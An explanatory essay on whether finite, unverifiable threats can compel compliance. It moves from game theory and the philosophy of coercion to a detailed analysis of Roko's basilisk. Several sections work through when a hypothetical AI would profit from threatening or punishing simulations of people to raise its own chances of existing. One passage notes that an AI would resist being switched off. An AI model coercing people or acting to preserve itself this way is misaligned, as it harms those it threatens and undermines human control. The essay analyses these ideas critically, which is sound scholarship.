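# Can a finite punishment enforce compliance when the threat cannot be verified?

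## Threats, credibility and the argument of 2010

A threat is an attempt to change what someone does by attaching a harm to one of their options. Robbers, states, trade unions and parents all make threats. Economists and military strategists began to analyse threats systematically in the 1950s as a branch of bargaining theory, and a philosophical literature on coercion followed from the late 1960s. The *punisher* is the agent that threatens a harm unless its demand is met, and the *target* is the agent whose behaviour the punisher wants to change. The target usually knows a fair amount about the punisher. For example, a shopkeeper who pays protection money may have seen a neighbour's shop damaged for not paying.

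The harder case is a target that cannot inspect the punisher, has no record of the punisher's past conduct, and may not even know whether the punisher exists. If the harm were infinite, the target might comply however small the chance of it, as in Pascal's wager. If the harm is finite, the size of the chance matters, and so does what each side would have to give up. The best-known example is *Roko's basilisk*, an argument that a user called Roko posted to the internet forum LessWrong in 2010. Its punisher is an artificial intelligence that nobody has built, but the argument's components come from the general theory of threats and are easier to understand first in more ordinary cases.

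### Threats, offers and warnings

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) reserves the word *threat* for a declared plan to respond to disobedience in a way that would leave both punisher and target worse off, so that the punisher would rather not carry it out once the target has disobeyed. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, at least if he would rather avoid a homicide trial. If he says instead that he will call the police, which he would want to do anyway if the trespasser stayed, he is only giving true information about his own incentives, and Schelling calls this a *warning*. To believe the warning, the trespasser need only believe that the landowner dislikes trespassers, but to believe the threat he needs some reason to think that the landowner would act against his own interest.

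Telling threats from offers takes a different test, because both can be worded the same way. A robber and a seller could each say, "If you pay me, I'll do this; if you don't, I'll do that." The usual test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its discussion of Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), compares the outcome the target likes less with a *baseline*, which is what the target would otherwise face. The proposal is a threat if that outcome is worse than the baseline. A robber's victim likes least the outcome in which she keeps her valuables and he harms her. People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so the robber has made a threat. A travel agent's customer likes least the outcome in which he pays nothing and gets no holiday. He was already in that position before he walked in, so the agent has made him an offer.

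"What would otherwise have happened" can be read in more than one way. Nozick's hard case is a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him, and most people feel that it is a threat. When the predicted and moral baselines differ, Nozick used whichever one the recipient would prefer. Harry Frankfurt rejected the appeal to a normal course of events altogether. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) gives his counterexample of a merchant who raises his prices. The merchant leaves his customers worse off than they were, yet he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction baseline", which is what remains when the proposer's own contribution is taken away.

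Under each of these tests, whether a proposal is a threat depends on facts about a situation that never comes about, not just on the proposal's wording. People can disagree about those facts. An agent that wants to refuse threats but still accept fair bargains therefore has to decide which proposals count as threats before it can follow its own rule.

### A game with two moves

Suppose the target moves first and either complies or defies. If it complies, it loses 10 units of whatever it cares about and the punisher gains 50. If it defies, the punisher can either punish, in which case the target loses 100 and the punisher loses 5, or do nothing, which leaves both at zero.

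Game theorists solve a game like this by *backward induction*, working from the last move to the first. The punisher moves last. Once the target has defied, the 50 is gone whatever the punisher does. Punishing would leave the punisher at minus 5 and dropping the matter would leave it at zero, so it drops the matter. The target can work this out. It would lose 10 for certain by complying and nothing by defying, so it defies.

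The same reasoning would hold if the harm were a million units instead of 100, provided that punishing leaves the punisher even slightly worse off. A bigger punishment gives the target more reason to fear it if it is carried out, but no reason to think that it will be.

In another pair of plans, the punisher plans to punish any defiance and the target plans to comply. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own plan alone. The target would swap a loss of 10 for a loss of 100, and the punisher would gain nothing because it never has to act on its plan. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because it depends on a punishment that the punisher would not carry out if the target defied. A *credible threat* is one that the target has good reason to expect the punisher to carry out, and the punisher has none in this game as it stands.

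The result assumes that the game happens once, nobody else is watching, the target knows the punisher's payoffs, and the punisher dislikes losing the 5. A punisher that enjoyed punishing would avoid the problem, but its announcement would then be a warning in Schelling's sense rather than a threat.

Threats are credible in ordinary life because of *commitment*, which is anything that ensures the punisher will punish even when it no longer benefits from doing so. Suppose the punisher arranges in advance to lose 8 units if it fails to punish. At its last move, it would lose 5 by punishing and 8 by not punishing, so it would punish. The target foresees this and complies, since it would lose 10 by complying and 100 by being punished. The punisher gains its 50 and loses neither the 5 nor the 8. Had it arranged to lose only 3 units, it would not have punished, and the target would have known that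 too. Schelling works through cases of this kind, in which someone attaches a finite penalty to his own backing down, and the penalty works only if it is greater than the loss from carrying out the threat. He also counts cruder devices as commitments, such as driving too fast to stop in time, handing the decision to a third party who would be glad to punish, or arranging matters so that backing down would publicly mark him as a coward.

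A punisher that remains free not to punish has less power over its adversary. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled the idea he started from: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

Schelling rejected the claim, made by the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, that a plausible threat must hurt the target more than the punisher. He used two small games with the same order of preferences but different numbers. In one, the punisher stands to lose far more than in the other if the target defies. The target gives way in both games if it believes that the punisher has bound itself, because it compares only its own loss from defying with its own loss from complying. If it does not believe this, it ignores the threat in both. Schelling therefore insists that some commitment, or at least the appearance of one, must lie behind the threat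 and be communicated to the target.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

The punisher in the two-move game gets into difficulty because, at its last move, it considers only what punishing would bring about, and punishing would only leave it worse off. This reasoning follows *causal decision theory*, the theory that one should judge an act only by what it brings about. It is the most popular theory among working decision theorists, according to LessWrong's article on the basilisk. Its critics point to cases in which people who follow it seem to do badly, and the 2010 argument depends on those cases.

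The most famous case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A player faces two boxes, one holding $1,000 and the other holding either $1 million or nothing, and may take both or only the uncertain one. A predictor with an excellent record has already studied the player, and has put the million in the uncertain box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the choice can't change what is in the boxes, and the two together always contain $1,000 more than the uncertain one alone. But if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, players who take both boxes average $11,000 and players who take one average $990,000. Taking one box has the higher average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the predictor pays people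 for being irrational, and that a rational player can do no more than regret not being one of them.

A second case replaces the predictor with a copy of the player. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In LessWrong's version, both get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player facing an exact copy of herself, who reasons just as she does, can only end up with $10 each or $1 each, so cooperating looks like the obvious choice. A causal decision theorist defects anyway, because she holds the copy's move fixed while she varies her own. If the copy cooperates, defecting pays her $15 instead of $10, and if the copy defects, it pays her $1 instead of nothing. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1 each.

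*Policy-based decision theories* are attempts to do better. They include timeless decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong; updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed from it; and the later, related functional decision theory. They all judge a whole decision rule, including the effects it has through other agents' predictions of it. The player against her copy asks which rule would serve best given that both of them will run it, and cooperates. In Newcomb's problem she takes one box, because the predictor responded to her rule. Nobody has fully formalised updateless decision theory, or proved whether or when agents that follow such theories would give in to blackmail.

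*The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a case that separates the two ways of thinking more sharply. God tosses a coin. If it had landed tails, God would have given a person $1 million, but only if that person would hand over $5 on heads. It has landed heads, and God asks for the $5. Most people who hear the problem keep their money, since they don't live in the world where they might have been rich. Yet anyone programming an AI before the toss would program it to pay, because with a fair coin that policy is worth almost half a million dollars on average and costs an average of $2.50. The essay extends this reasoning to people, arguing that making a decision is a little like choosing how one is programmed.

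The case shows the difference between judging a policy before the fact, when the other party has yet to choose, and judging a single act after the fact, when the choice has been made. A punisher whose target has just defied it is in roughly the same position as the person who sees the coin land heads. Punishing now lowers its payoff by 5 and gains nothing, though being the kind of agent that punishes might have gained it 50. If the reasoning about the $5 is sound, and if the target's choice depended on what the punisher would do, then a punisher could make a credible threat without any outside penalty for breaking its word.

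A punisher could perhaps make a threat without ever communicating with the target. Two copies of the same agent playing a prisoner's dilemma exchange no messages, and neither one's move affects the other's, but their moves match because the same reasoning produces both. Decision theorists call this kind of coordination *acausal*. It involves no exotic physics, such as signals travelling backwards in time. An *acausal threat* is meant to work through the target's reasoning about the punisher, without any message or other causal contact from the punisher. The target considers what kind of agent might exist, works out what that agent would do to those who defied it, and acts on the answer.

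An acausal threat fits poorly with Nozick's older conditions for coercion, which require that the punisher communicate a claim to the target and that the target find it credible. The punisher in an acausal threat communicates nothing, so the target's picture of the punisher has to serve as both the message and the evidence for it.

### What Roko argued

Roko's July 2010 post combined these ideas with Yudkowsky's proposal for what a safe and powerful AI should aim at. The proposal, called *coherent extrapolated volition*, was a hypothetical procedure by which an AI would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. Roko considered a superintelligent AI that followed this procedure and also reasoned acausally.

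Such an AI would do an enormous amount of good, he argued, so by its own values it should want to exist as soon as possible and to make its arrival more likely. Its arrival depends partly on whether people who understand existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity or ruin its future) pay for work on reducing them. The AI might therefore have committed itself in advance to punish those who knew about the risks and gave less than all of their disposable income. The prospect of punishment would make them give more, which would raise the odds of a good outcome. The AI would particularly target people who had thought about this argument, because they were best able to simulate its reasoning. Roko granted that the punishment would be unjust, but thought it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

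Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, since an AI designed to serve human values would end up harming the people who had cared most about getting it right. He did not conclude that people should pay. His argument was a criticism of Yudkowsky's proposal, but later retellings often present it as a recruiting pitch for the project.

What Roko described is a threat by any of the baselines above. A person who hears about a future AI and keeps her savings does not ordinarily expect to be punished for it, has done nothing to deserve punishment, and would face none without the AI.

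LessWrong's article reconstructs the logic with two agents who live at different times. The earlier one, the target, knows the later one's exact source code and is certain that it will exist. The code describes an agent that does things the target likes if the target left it a large sum of money, and things the target dislikes otherwise. If the later agent followed causal decision theory, the target would see from the code that it would never waste resources on a decision long past, and could ignore the threat. If the later agent follows a policy-based theory, it can recognise that the target effectively has a working copy of it in mind, so their decisions are linked like those of copies in the prisoner's dilemma. The later agent then seems able to blackmail someone who lived before it did.

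The conclusion depends mostly on those two stipulations, exact knowledge of the code and certainty that the punisher will exist. No living person has either about a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky has stressed the lack of knowledge, and has also objected that an AI that already exists would do better not to use resources on punishing anyone.

### How the forum took it

Yudkowsky replied angrily to the post, deleted it and its comments, and banned the subject from the forum for several years. He later wrote that he had never thought Roko was right. He said he had worried that some unexamined variant of the idea might work, and he saw no benefit to readers in learning about any version of it.

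The forum's members mostly rejected the argument. Commenters objected at the time that an AI would have no reason to follow through once it existed. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a post on the forum itself, states that other users did not generally accept Roko's arguments, and adds that anyone with a few points of reputation could post there. Many outsiders nevertheless concluded that the members must have believed the argument. An anonymous editor of RationalWiki, a site critical of the forum, inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments within a few months, and a 2014 article in *Slate* said that at least some members accepted all of the argument's premises.

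These are the forum's own accounts of itself, and the ban destroyed much of the record that could have confirmed them. But there is less evidence for the opposite claim. As LessWrong's article points out, the writers who repeated it cited only the moderation as evidence. Some people did take the idea seriously. Roko seems to have thought that it might work, and he reported that one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, had found it severely distressing. The long-time member Gwern said that "only a few" took it very seriously.

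### The version without benevolence

Roko's AI is oddly both kind enough to save the world and willing to punish its own supporters for not giving enough. Yudkowsky denied that an AI that tortured and blackmailed people could count as friendly, because those acts are contrary to ordinary human values. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later forum post, also calls this particular entity unlikely to exist. The post describes the entity's aim as being created "earlier and in more worlds than it otherwise would have been", to benefit the many at the expense of a few.

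In the simpler version of the argument, the punisher wants only to exist in more worlds and has no plan to improve anyone's life. "Worlds" here means possible histories, some likelier than others, and the punisher's *share of worlds* is the combined probability of the histories in which it exists. It hopes to increase this share by threatening a finite harm to anyone who could have helped bring it about but did not.

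If the punisher is not assumed to be benevolent, Roko's moral conclusion no longer follows, because the story is no longer an objection to one particular design for a well-meaning AI. Yudkowsky's objection that no friendly agent would behave this way no longer applies either. The punisher need not even be an AI. It could be any agent whose existence depended on the help of people who could think about it beforehand. The remaining question is about incentives. By the time the agent can punish anyone, it already exists in that world, so punishing people there cannot help bring it into existence. Any benefit must come from other worlds, through the choices of targets who expected it to punish.

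## What the punisher gains and what it pays

LessWrong's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky's objection that a future agent that carries out its threat "just expends resources at no gain to itself". That holds for the punisher's own world, but the finite-cost argument is about other worlds. A punisher that cares about those worlds could punish as part of a policy that brings gains there, and punishing might take very few resources.

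A forum post of April 2026 gave the condition in words. The expense of punishing would put the punisher off only if the extra worlds were worth less to it than the resources it would have to set aside in the worlds where it punished. In symbols, let *p* be the share of worlds in which the punisher exists, *g* the share that the policy adds, *V* the value to the punisher of existing in one world, and *c* the cost of punishing in one world. Before the fact, the policy pays if

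*g* × *V* > *p* × *c*

Suppose that the punisher exists in 0.1 of worlds, that punishing uses up one billionth of a world's resources, and that full compliance would add one in 100,000 to its share. If existing in a world is worth all of that world's resources, the gain is 0.00001 of a world. The cost is a tenth of a billionth, or 0.0000000001 of a world. The gain is 100,000 times the cost. (Strictly, the punisher would have to pay in the added worlds too, but they are so few that counting them changes the answer by one part in 10,000.)

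The example slightly overstates the punisher's losses, because it counts punishment everywhere even though full compliance would leave nobody to punish. If the threat had only 1/100,000 of the effect of full compliance, the policy's gains would still roughly equal its losses.

Dividing both sides by *p* gives a simpler test. Going from 0.1 to 0.10001 is an increase of one part in 10,000, so the policy benefits the punisher as long as punishing uses up less than one ten-thousandth of a world's value. Rarity alone doesn't change this threshold. A punisher that existed in one world in a million would break even at the same loss per world if compliance also raised its share by one part in 10,000.

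All three inputs are made up, and no evidence fixes any of them. What the arithmetic does establish is that a small cost can be worth paying for a small gain, provided that four things are true:

- The punisher values existing in worlds other than its own.
- The same policy is in force across those worlds.
- Targets can affect whether the punisher exists.
- What targets do depends on the policy.

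### Caring about other worlds

If the punisher cares only about its own world, it gains nothing, and even a billionth is too much to give up. Almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to go on existing, since it can then pursue the goal better, but that reason applies only to its own future. An AI with the goal of curing diseases in its world has a reason to stop people from switching it off, but no reason to care whether a similar AI appears in a world it can never reach. To care about that, it would need a goal that covers many worlds, such as curing diseases wherever there are any, or having as many worlds as possible contain something like itself.

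*V* has to be the value of the punisher existing minus the value of whatever would exist in its place. If the punisher's goal is to cure diseases, and the worlds where it doesn't exist mostly contain another AI that cures them 99.9 per cent as well, then each added world is worth only a thousandth as much to it, and its gain falls from 100,000 times its loss to 100 times. The argument therefore works best for a punisher whose goals nobody else would serve.

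Even an agent that cares about other worlds has to be willing to accept a loss in this one, like the person in *The Hour I First Believed* who hands over $5 after the coin lands heads. The programmer who would build an AI to accept such a loss has a stake in both outcomes and doesn't yet know which she will get.

Nobody plays the programmer's role for the punisher. The punisher doesn't exist before the targets choose, and the people who might build it are the targets, who have no obvious reason to make it willing to punish them. After learning that it exists, it would have to decide on its own to reason as if the targets had not yet chosen.

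Roko's benevolent AI would instead have gained mainly by arriving earlier. RationalWiki's article, also called *Roko's basilisk*, explains that this might matter to the AI because more than 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved them. The article is hostile to the forum, though it quotes Roko's deleted post at some length. A benevolent punisher also loses more by punishing, because it cares about the people it punishes. A punisher that is indifferent to its targets loses only the resources it uses. Dropping the assumption of benevolence therefore makes the punisher easier to imagine and also reduces what it loses by punishing.

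### One policy in many worlds

The punisher has to punish in different worlds from the ones the policy adds. Each version of the punisher bears the burden of punishing in its own world, while any benefit it gets comes from what targets expect in other worlds. If each version decided separately, each would do best to leave the punishing to the others. Economists call this a free-rider problem, and it usually arises over things like street lighting, which people enjoy whether or not they have paid for it.

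One proposed way out is that the versions don't decide separately. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds. This idea combines evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for, with the possibility that a multiverse contains huge numbers of agents whose decisions correlate with one's own. If such an agent moves a dollar from something that only it values to something that all of them value, the others do the same, so it gets much more of the shared good than one dollar would buy. Forethought is discussing goods such as a better future, and calls the mechanism only plausibly strong. But a punisher could reason in the same way about a billionth of its world, as long as each version valued the existence of the others.

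The correlation need not be perfect, and we can roughly estimate how much a weak correlation hurts the punisher. Suppose punishers come in ten equally common kinds, which decide independently and care only about worlds containing their own kind. Targets can't tell the kinds apart, so assume they comply in proportion to how many of the ten would punish. A kind that decides to punish bears a tenth of the total loss from punishing. It produces a tenth of the total compliance, but only a tenth of the resulting worlds contain its own kind. Its gain is therefore a hundredth of the original gain and its loss a tenth of the original loss, so the gain is now 10,000 times the loss. With 100,000 kinds, the two would be equal.

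It is hard to know whether 100,000 kinds is a lot. Two AIs with different hardware and training would presumably agree about long division, and they might also agree about whether to punish, if that question has one right answer that any capable reasoner finds. If the answer depends on details of their hardware or training, there could easily be more than 100,000 kinds.

### What targets can change

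In LessWrong's reconstruction of Roko's argument, the earlier agent is certain that the later one will exist. That assumption causes no problem there, because the later agent wants money. But it would leave a punisher that wanted a bigger share of worlds with no reason to punish. If the punisher will exist whatever anyone does, nobody can make its existence more likely, and *g* is zero.

Targets might still bring the punisher about sooner. An earlier start was valuable to Roko's AI, which had people to save in the meantime, but a selfish punisher would gain much less from it. Suppose that the punisher will last ten billion years and that compliance brings it forward by one year. In each world, it gains a ten-billionth of the value of existing and gives up a billionth to punish, so it loses ten times what it gains. It would need to start ten years earlier to break even.

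One in 100,000 is also the combined effect of all the targets. If a million people could help equally, each would add one in 100 billion to the punisher's share. Punishing each person would use a millionth of the resources needed to punish them all, so the gain from each would still be 100,000 times the resources used. Real influence is spread far less evenly. A few investors, engineers and officials might noticeably affect whether a particular kind of AI gets built, while most people would have hardly any effect. A target with less than one 100,000th of the average influence isn't worth punishing.

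Roko thought that the AI would single out people who had considered his argument. On this accounting, such a person is worth threatening only if she can act on the argument and knows which actions would help. Money given to an AI project, for example, might bring about a different AI from the one that made the threat.

Help counts only if it would not have happened without the policy. People who build AI for profit or out of curiosity would do so anyway, and the punisher gains nothing by threatening them. (Whether the others respond to the policy itself, or only to a belief about it that would be the same if it were false, is a separate matter.)

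The threat can also make the punisher less likely to exist, by leading people to react as Roko did. He took the prospect of punishment as a reason to change the design, and RationalWiki's article quotes him as wanting to replace the proposed goal with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". *g* is therefore the share that frightened helpers add minus the share that alarmed opponents take away. If the two groups have equal effects, *g* is zero and the policy gains nothing, even if punishing uses no resources. If the opponents have more effect, the punisher would do better not to be the sort of agent that punishes.

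Uncertainty about *g* is a more serious difficulty than the resources punishing could require. Physics and engineering put some limits on those resources, but there is no comparable way to work out *g*, and nobody can be sure that it is even positive.

### Branches and mere possibilities

The word "worlds" covers at least two different things, and arguments about acausal threats often slide from one to the other.

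Some physicists hold that when a quantum event has several possible outcomes, all of them happen, each in its own branch of reality. On this *many-worlds interpretation*, which other physicists reject, the branches are as real as our own. They share our laws of nature and our history up to the point where they split off. Physicists call them Everett branches, after Hugh Everett, and quantum theory gives each one a weight.

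A merely possible world is a way things could have gone. Giving it a probability of 0.1 expresses some confidence that it is the actual world. If it isn't, it doesn't exist. *Modal realism*, by contrast, holds that every possible world exists, including worlds with quite different laws of nature. This claim goes far beyond anything in quantum mechanics.

RationalWiki's article slides from many-worlds to modal realism. It attributes to Yudkowsky the view that anything that could happen does happen in some Everett branch, and adds in brackets that this means modal realism is true. Many-worlds does not imply modal realism, because its branches contain only the outcomes that the actual laws allow from the actual starting point. The forum post of April 2026 makes a similar move. It treats the punisher's probability as its proportion of a "mathematical" universe containing every logical structure,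 but later refers to the number of physical universes the punisher inhabits.

What the punisher gains depends on whether the other worlds it has in mind are real branches or mere possibilities. If they are real, the added worlds contain actual versions of the punisher, and an agent that wanted more of itself could value them like any other possession. If they are only possible, a punisher that exists would give up real resources for worlds that don't. It could still defend this as following the best policy, as someone might defend handing over $5 after heads, but it would have to be unusually committed to such policies.

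The two readings can also give different numbers. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI of the relevant kind is technically possible. Technical possibility is the same in all branches that share our physics, so the forecaster's 10 per cent doesn't mean that the AI appears in a tenth of them. The AI appears in none of them if it is impossible, but could appear in nearly all of them if it is possible and so useful that people nearly always build it. In that case, compliance would increase its share of branches only slightly.

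Roko's original post had a different problem with weights. In the "Quantum Billionaire Trick" mentioned in its title, as RationalWiki's article describes it, a worried donor firmly commits to giving any lottery winnings to AI research and then buys a ticket. Since she would win in some Everett branch, she would have kept her side of the bargain with the AI for the price of a ticket. Roko answered "sure" when asked in the comments whether he was really doing this.

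The trick looks much weaker once the branches are weighted, because the mere existence of a branch in which the donor pays is of almost no use to a punisher that cares about its share of worlds. If the donor buys a $2 ticket with a one-in-100-million chance of winning $100 million, she gives away $100 million in one 100-millionth of the branches, an average of $1 per branch. She could have given the $2 directly in every branch. Unless very large donations do more good per dollar than small ones, the punisher would prefer the $2.

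### Is punishing too expensive?

Punishing a target could take a lot of work, because she may have died long before the punisher exists. In most versions of the argument, the punisher instead runs a computer simulation of her and punishes the simulation. To do this, it has to find out what she did, reconstruct her mind, and use computing power that it could have put towards its own aims. One objection to the argument is that no sensible agent would devote these resources to punishment.

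This is a different complaint from Yudkowsky's. One objection is that punishing gains nothing, so any resources used on it are wasted. The other is that the gain is too small to justify the resources used. The April 2026 reply addresses only the second objection. Its first answer is the condition behind the inequality, and it doesn't estimate the resources that punishing would take.

Whether punishment takes as little as a billionth of the punisher's power depends on how powerful the punisher is. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If simulating a person takes a million times as much, which is a pessimistic assumption for the punisher, each simulation needs 20 megawatts. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a punisher that captured all of it could simulate about 19 billion people on a billionth of that power, more than twice the number of people now alive.

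The objection that punishment takes too much energy is weak against a punisher that commands a star, but strong against one that has a single one-gigawatt power station. A billionth of that station's supply is one watt, which wouldn't run even one brain at natural efficiency. On the figures in the running example, the punisher can use at most a ten-thousandth of its supply, or 100 kilowatts, for punishment. At 20 megawatts a person, punishing one target continuously would take 200 times that. A finite punishment need occupy only part of the punisher's existence, and one year of punishment in every thousand would bring the average down to 20 kilowatts per target. Even then, the punisher would have enough power for only five targets.

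Missing information may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. RationalWiki's article points out that an accurate simulation would need an enormous amount of information about the target, most of which would no longer exist, and that recovering it would mean reversing entropy. If so, no amount of resources would let the punisher make an exact copy of a long-dead target.

The April 2026 post suggests that the punisher could use less accurate simulations, for instance of roughly average people who had thoughts like the target's. This would certainly take less computation, but it can also weaken the threat. Someone who cares what happens to an exact copy of herself, as many people on the forum do, may not feel the same about a stranger who once had the same idea. RationalWiki notes that a target who doesn't identify with the simulation at all has no selfish reason to comply, and the punisher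 then has no incentive to punish.

The punisher might also lose resources if other powerful agents object to what it does. The April 2026 post considers an expected loss of a millionth of the punisher's resources to retaliation by a friendlier superintelligence. That would be a thousand times the resources used for the punishment itself. In the running example, the ratio of the punisher's gain to its total losses would fall from 100,000 to about 100, so it would still benefit from the policy. It would no longer benefit if the expected loss exceeded one ten-thousandth of its resources.

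### Punishing in only a few worlds

The April 2026 reply gives a second answer to the objection from expense. The punisher could adopt a policy of punishing only in worlds with some rare, random feature. For example, it might measure a quantity unrelated to the target's conduct and punish only if the last three digits were all zeros. In the other 999 out of 1,000 worlds, it would leave defiers alone and use no resources on punishing them.

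The punisher loses less, but the target also has less reason to comply. Suppose the target would lose 1,000 units of whatever she cares about if punished and 10 if she complied, and that she takes the punisher's share of worlds, 0.1, as the probability that it exists in hers.

| How often the punisher punishes defiers where it exists | Average cost, as a fraction of a world | Expected harm to a defier |
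|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 in 10 billion | 100 units |
| 1 world in 10 | 1 in 100 billion | 10 units |
| 1 world in 1,000 | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.1 units |

Both columns shrink by the same factor, so the punisher gets the same expected harm per unit spent as before. A target who knows about the arrangement has good reason to comply in the top row and is indifferent in the middle row. In the bottom row she is clearly better off defying, so the policy achieves nothing, although the punisher also spends almost nothing on it.

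Randomising helps a punisher whose threat is larger than it needs to be. In the table, the punisher could punish in slightly more than a tenth of its worlds and still give the target enough reason to comply. This would save nearly nine-tenths of the resources it uses on punishment, but those were already trivial compared with the gain. The saving would matter if punishing took far more resources. If it used up a thousandth of a world instead of a billionth, always punishing would use an average of one ten-thousandth of a world, ten times the gain. Punishing in only one world in ten would reduce that average to the size of the gain, but would leave the target indifferent between complying and defying. To gain more than it uses, the punisher would have to threaten a greater harm without using proportionately more resources.

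Punishing more severely in fewer worlds can save a punisher some money if part of the cost is fixed. Suppose half of the expense in each world goes on working out who defied, however severe the punishment, and the other half rises in proportion to severity. A punisher that punishes ten times as severely in a tenth of its worlds creates the same expected harm and spends the same on severity on average. But it investigates in only a tenth of its worlds, so its total spending falls by 45 per cent. That is useful, but far less than the thousandfold saving the idea seems to offer.

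Drawing lots also doesn't reduce what the punisher gives up in the worlds that the draw selects. There it still gives up the full billionth, while its counterparts in other worlds give up nothing, and it has the same reason as before to ignore the result.

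## How severe and how likely the punishment must be

A target who would lose 10 units by complying and 1,000 if punished should comply if the risk of punishment is above 1 in 100. Daniel Ellsberg called this threshold the *critical risk*. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, describes a game in which the target can resist or comply and the threatener can punish or accept. The threat can work even if the target doubts it, as long as the target thinks the risk of punishment is above the threshold.

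How plausible that is depends on the stakes. Let *C* be the cost of complying and *H* the harm threatened. Let *d* be the probability that the punisher punishes the target if she defies, and *a* the probability that it punishes her even if she complies. Defying costs her *d* × *H* on average, and complying costs *C* + *a* × *H*. She should comply if

*d* − *a* > *C* / *H*

The left side is the net risk and the right side is the critical risk.

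Suppose that complying does the target 1 unit of harm and the punishment does 10,000. The critical risk is then 1 in 10,000. If a unit is as bad as a day of unpaid work, the target should work one unpaid day to avoid a chance slightly above 1 in 10,000 of working unpaid for about 27 years.

The net risk is the amount by which defying raises the chance of punishment, so a punisher that harmed everyone equally would give no reason to comply. The net risk must also account for the possibility that there is no punisher. If the punisher exists with probability 0.1, its chance of punishing a defier must exceed its chance of punishing a complier by at least 1 in 1,000 for the net risk to reach the critical level of 1 in 10,000. Suppose instead that it would punish 5 per cent of defiers and 4.95 per cent of compliers. A defier then faces a 1 in 200 chance of punishment, fifty times the critical risk,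 but she should still defy, because complying would lower that chance by only 1 in 20,000, half the critical risk.

The size of the demand matters as much as the size of the harm. Roko's AI demanded all of a person's disposable income. If giving that up is as bad as 1,000 days of unpaid work, the critical risk rises to 1 in 10. A punisher with a 1 in 10 chance of existing would then have to punish everyone who defies it and spare everyone who complies just to make the target indifferent.

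Ellsberg later used the idea to explain why American threats worked against the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 but failed against North Vietnam in 1964 and 1965. He had worked on both cases, and in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970) he argued that the Soviet leaders could remove their missiles without endangering their regime, and that public support in America made the final ultimatum believable. North Vietnam's leaders were being asked to abandon a struggle they considered vital, so their critical risk was much higher. They also had good reason to doubt that American voters would support the bombing for long. The United States was far stronger than North Vietnam but could do little to lower that critical risk or make its threat more believable. It also never told Hanoi precisely what it wanted, so Hanoi had little reason to expect that trying to comply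 would protect it.

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's *resolve* as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it will run in order to prevail. Resolve rises with what the state would lose by backing down and falls as the possible catastrophe gets worse, just as *C* / *H* does. Two states that can destroy each other can't credibly threaten a deliberate all-out attack. Following Schelling, Powell argues that they can instead prolong a crisis that might get out of hand, and that a modest risk of catastrophe may be enough to make one of them back down.

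Someone trying to influence an opponent sometimes wants the opponent's critical risk to be high. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, applied the term to the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. He wanted that threshold to be high so that an ambiguous radar signal wouldn't be enough to start a war.

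### Buying severity instead of likelihood

In this calculation, the target's choice depends only on the product of harm and net risk, so a punisher can double one and halve the other without changing that choice. Becker (1968) applied this reasoning to criminal law in *Crime and Punishment*. Crime and the effort to fight it both impose losses on society, and Becker looked for the combination of punishment and probability of conviction that would minimise the total loss, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*.

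Suppose a driver gains $9 by parking illegally. A $100 fine with a 1 in 10 chance of detection costs her $10 on average, and so does a $10,000 fine with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Either would deter her, but the larger fine saves the city money because it needs hardly any more paperwork and about 99 per cent fewer wardens. The city can't raise the fine indefinitely, though, because she can't pay more than she owns. If everything she owns is worth $50,000, the city has to catch at least one offence in about 5,600 to deter her.

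Becker also recognised that people may respond differently to fines with the same average cost. Someone who dislikes financial risk will fear a rare, heavy fine more than a frequent, light one. Measuring *H* by how bad the punishment is for the target, rather than in dollars or years, accounts for this, but it also means that doubling a punishment's length doesn't necessarily double *H*.

In the 1970s, the economist James Mirrlees showed how far severity can make up for a low likelihood of punishment when there is no limit on the harm a punishment can do. An employer wants a worker to make an effort but sees only her output, which depends partly on luck. Suppose her output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 if she works hard and on 0 if she doesn't, and that working hard leaves her 1 unit worse off. The employer punishes her only when output falls below a very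 low cut-off, and sets the penalty just high enough to make the effort worthwhile for her.

| Cut-off | Chance of the penalty if she shirks | Chance if she works hard | Penalty needed | Average harm to a hard worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 741 | 47 | 0.063 |
| −4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 3.5 million | 32,000 | 0.009 |
| −6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 780 billion | 1 billion | 0.001 |

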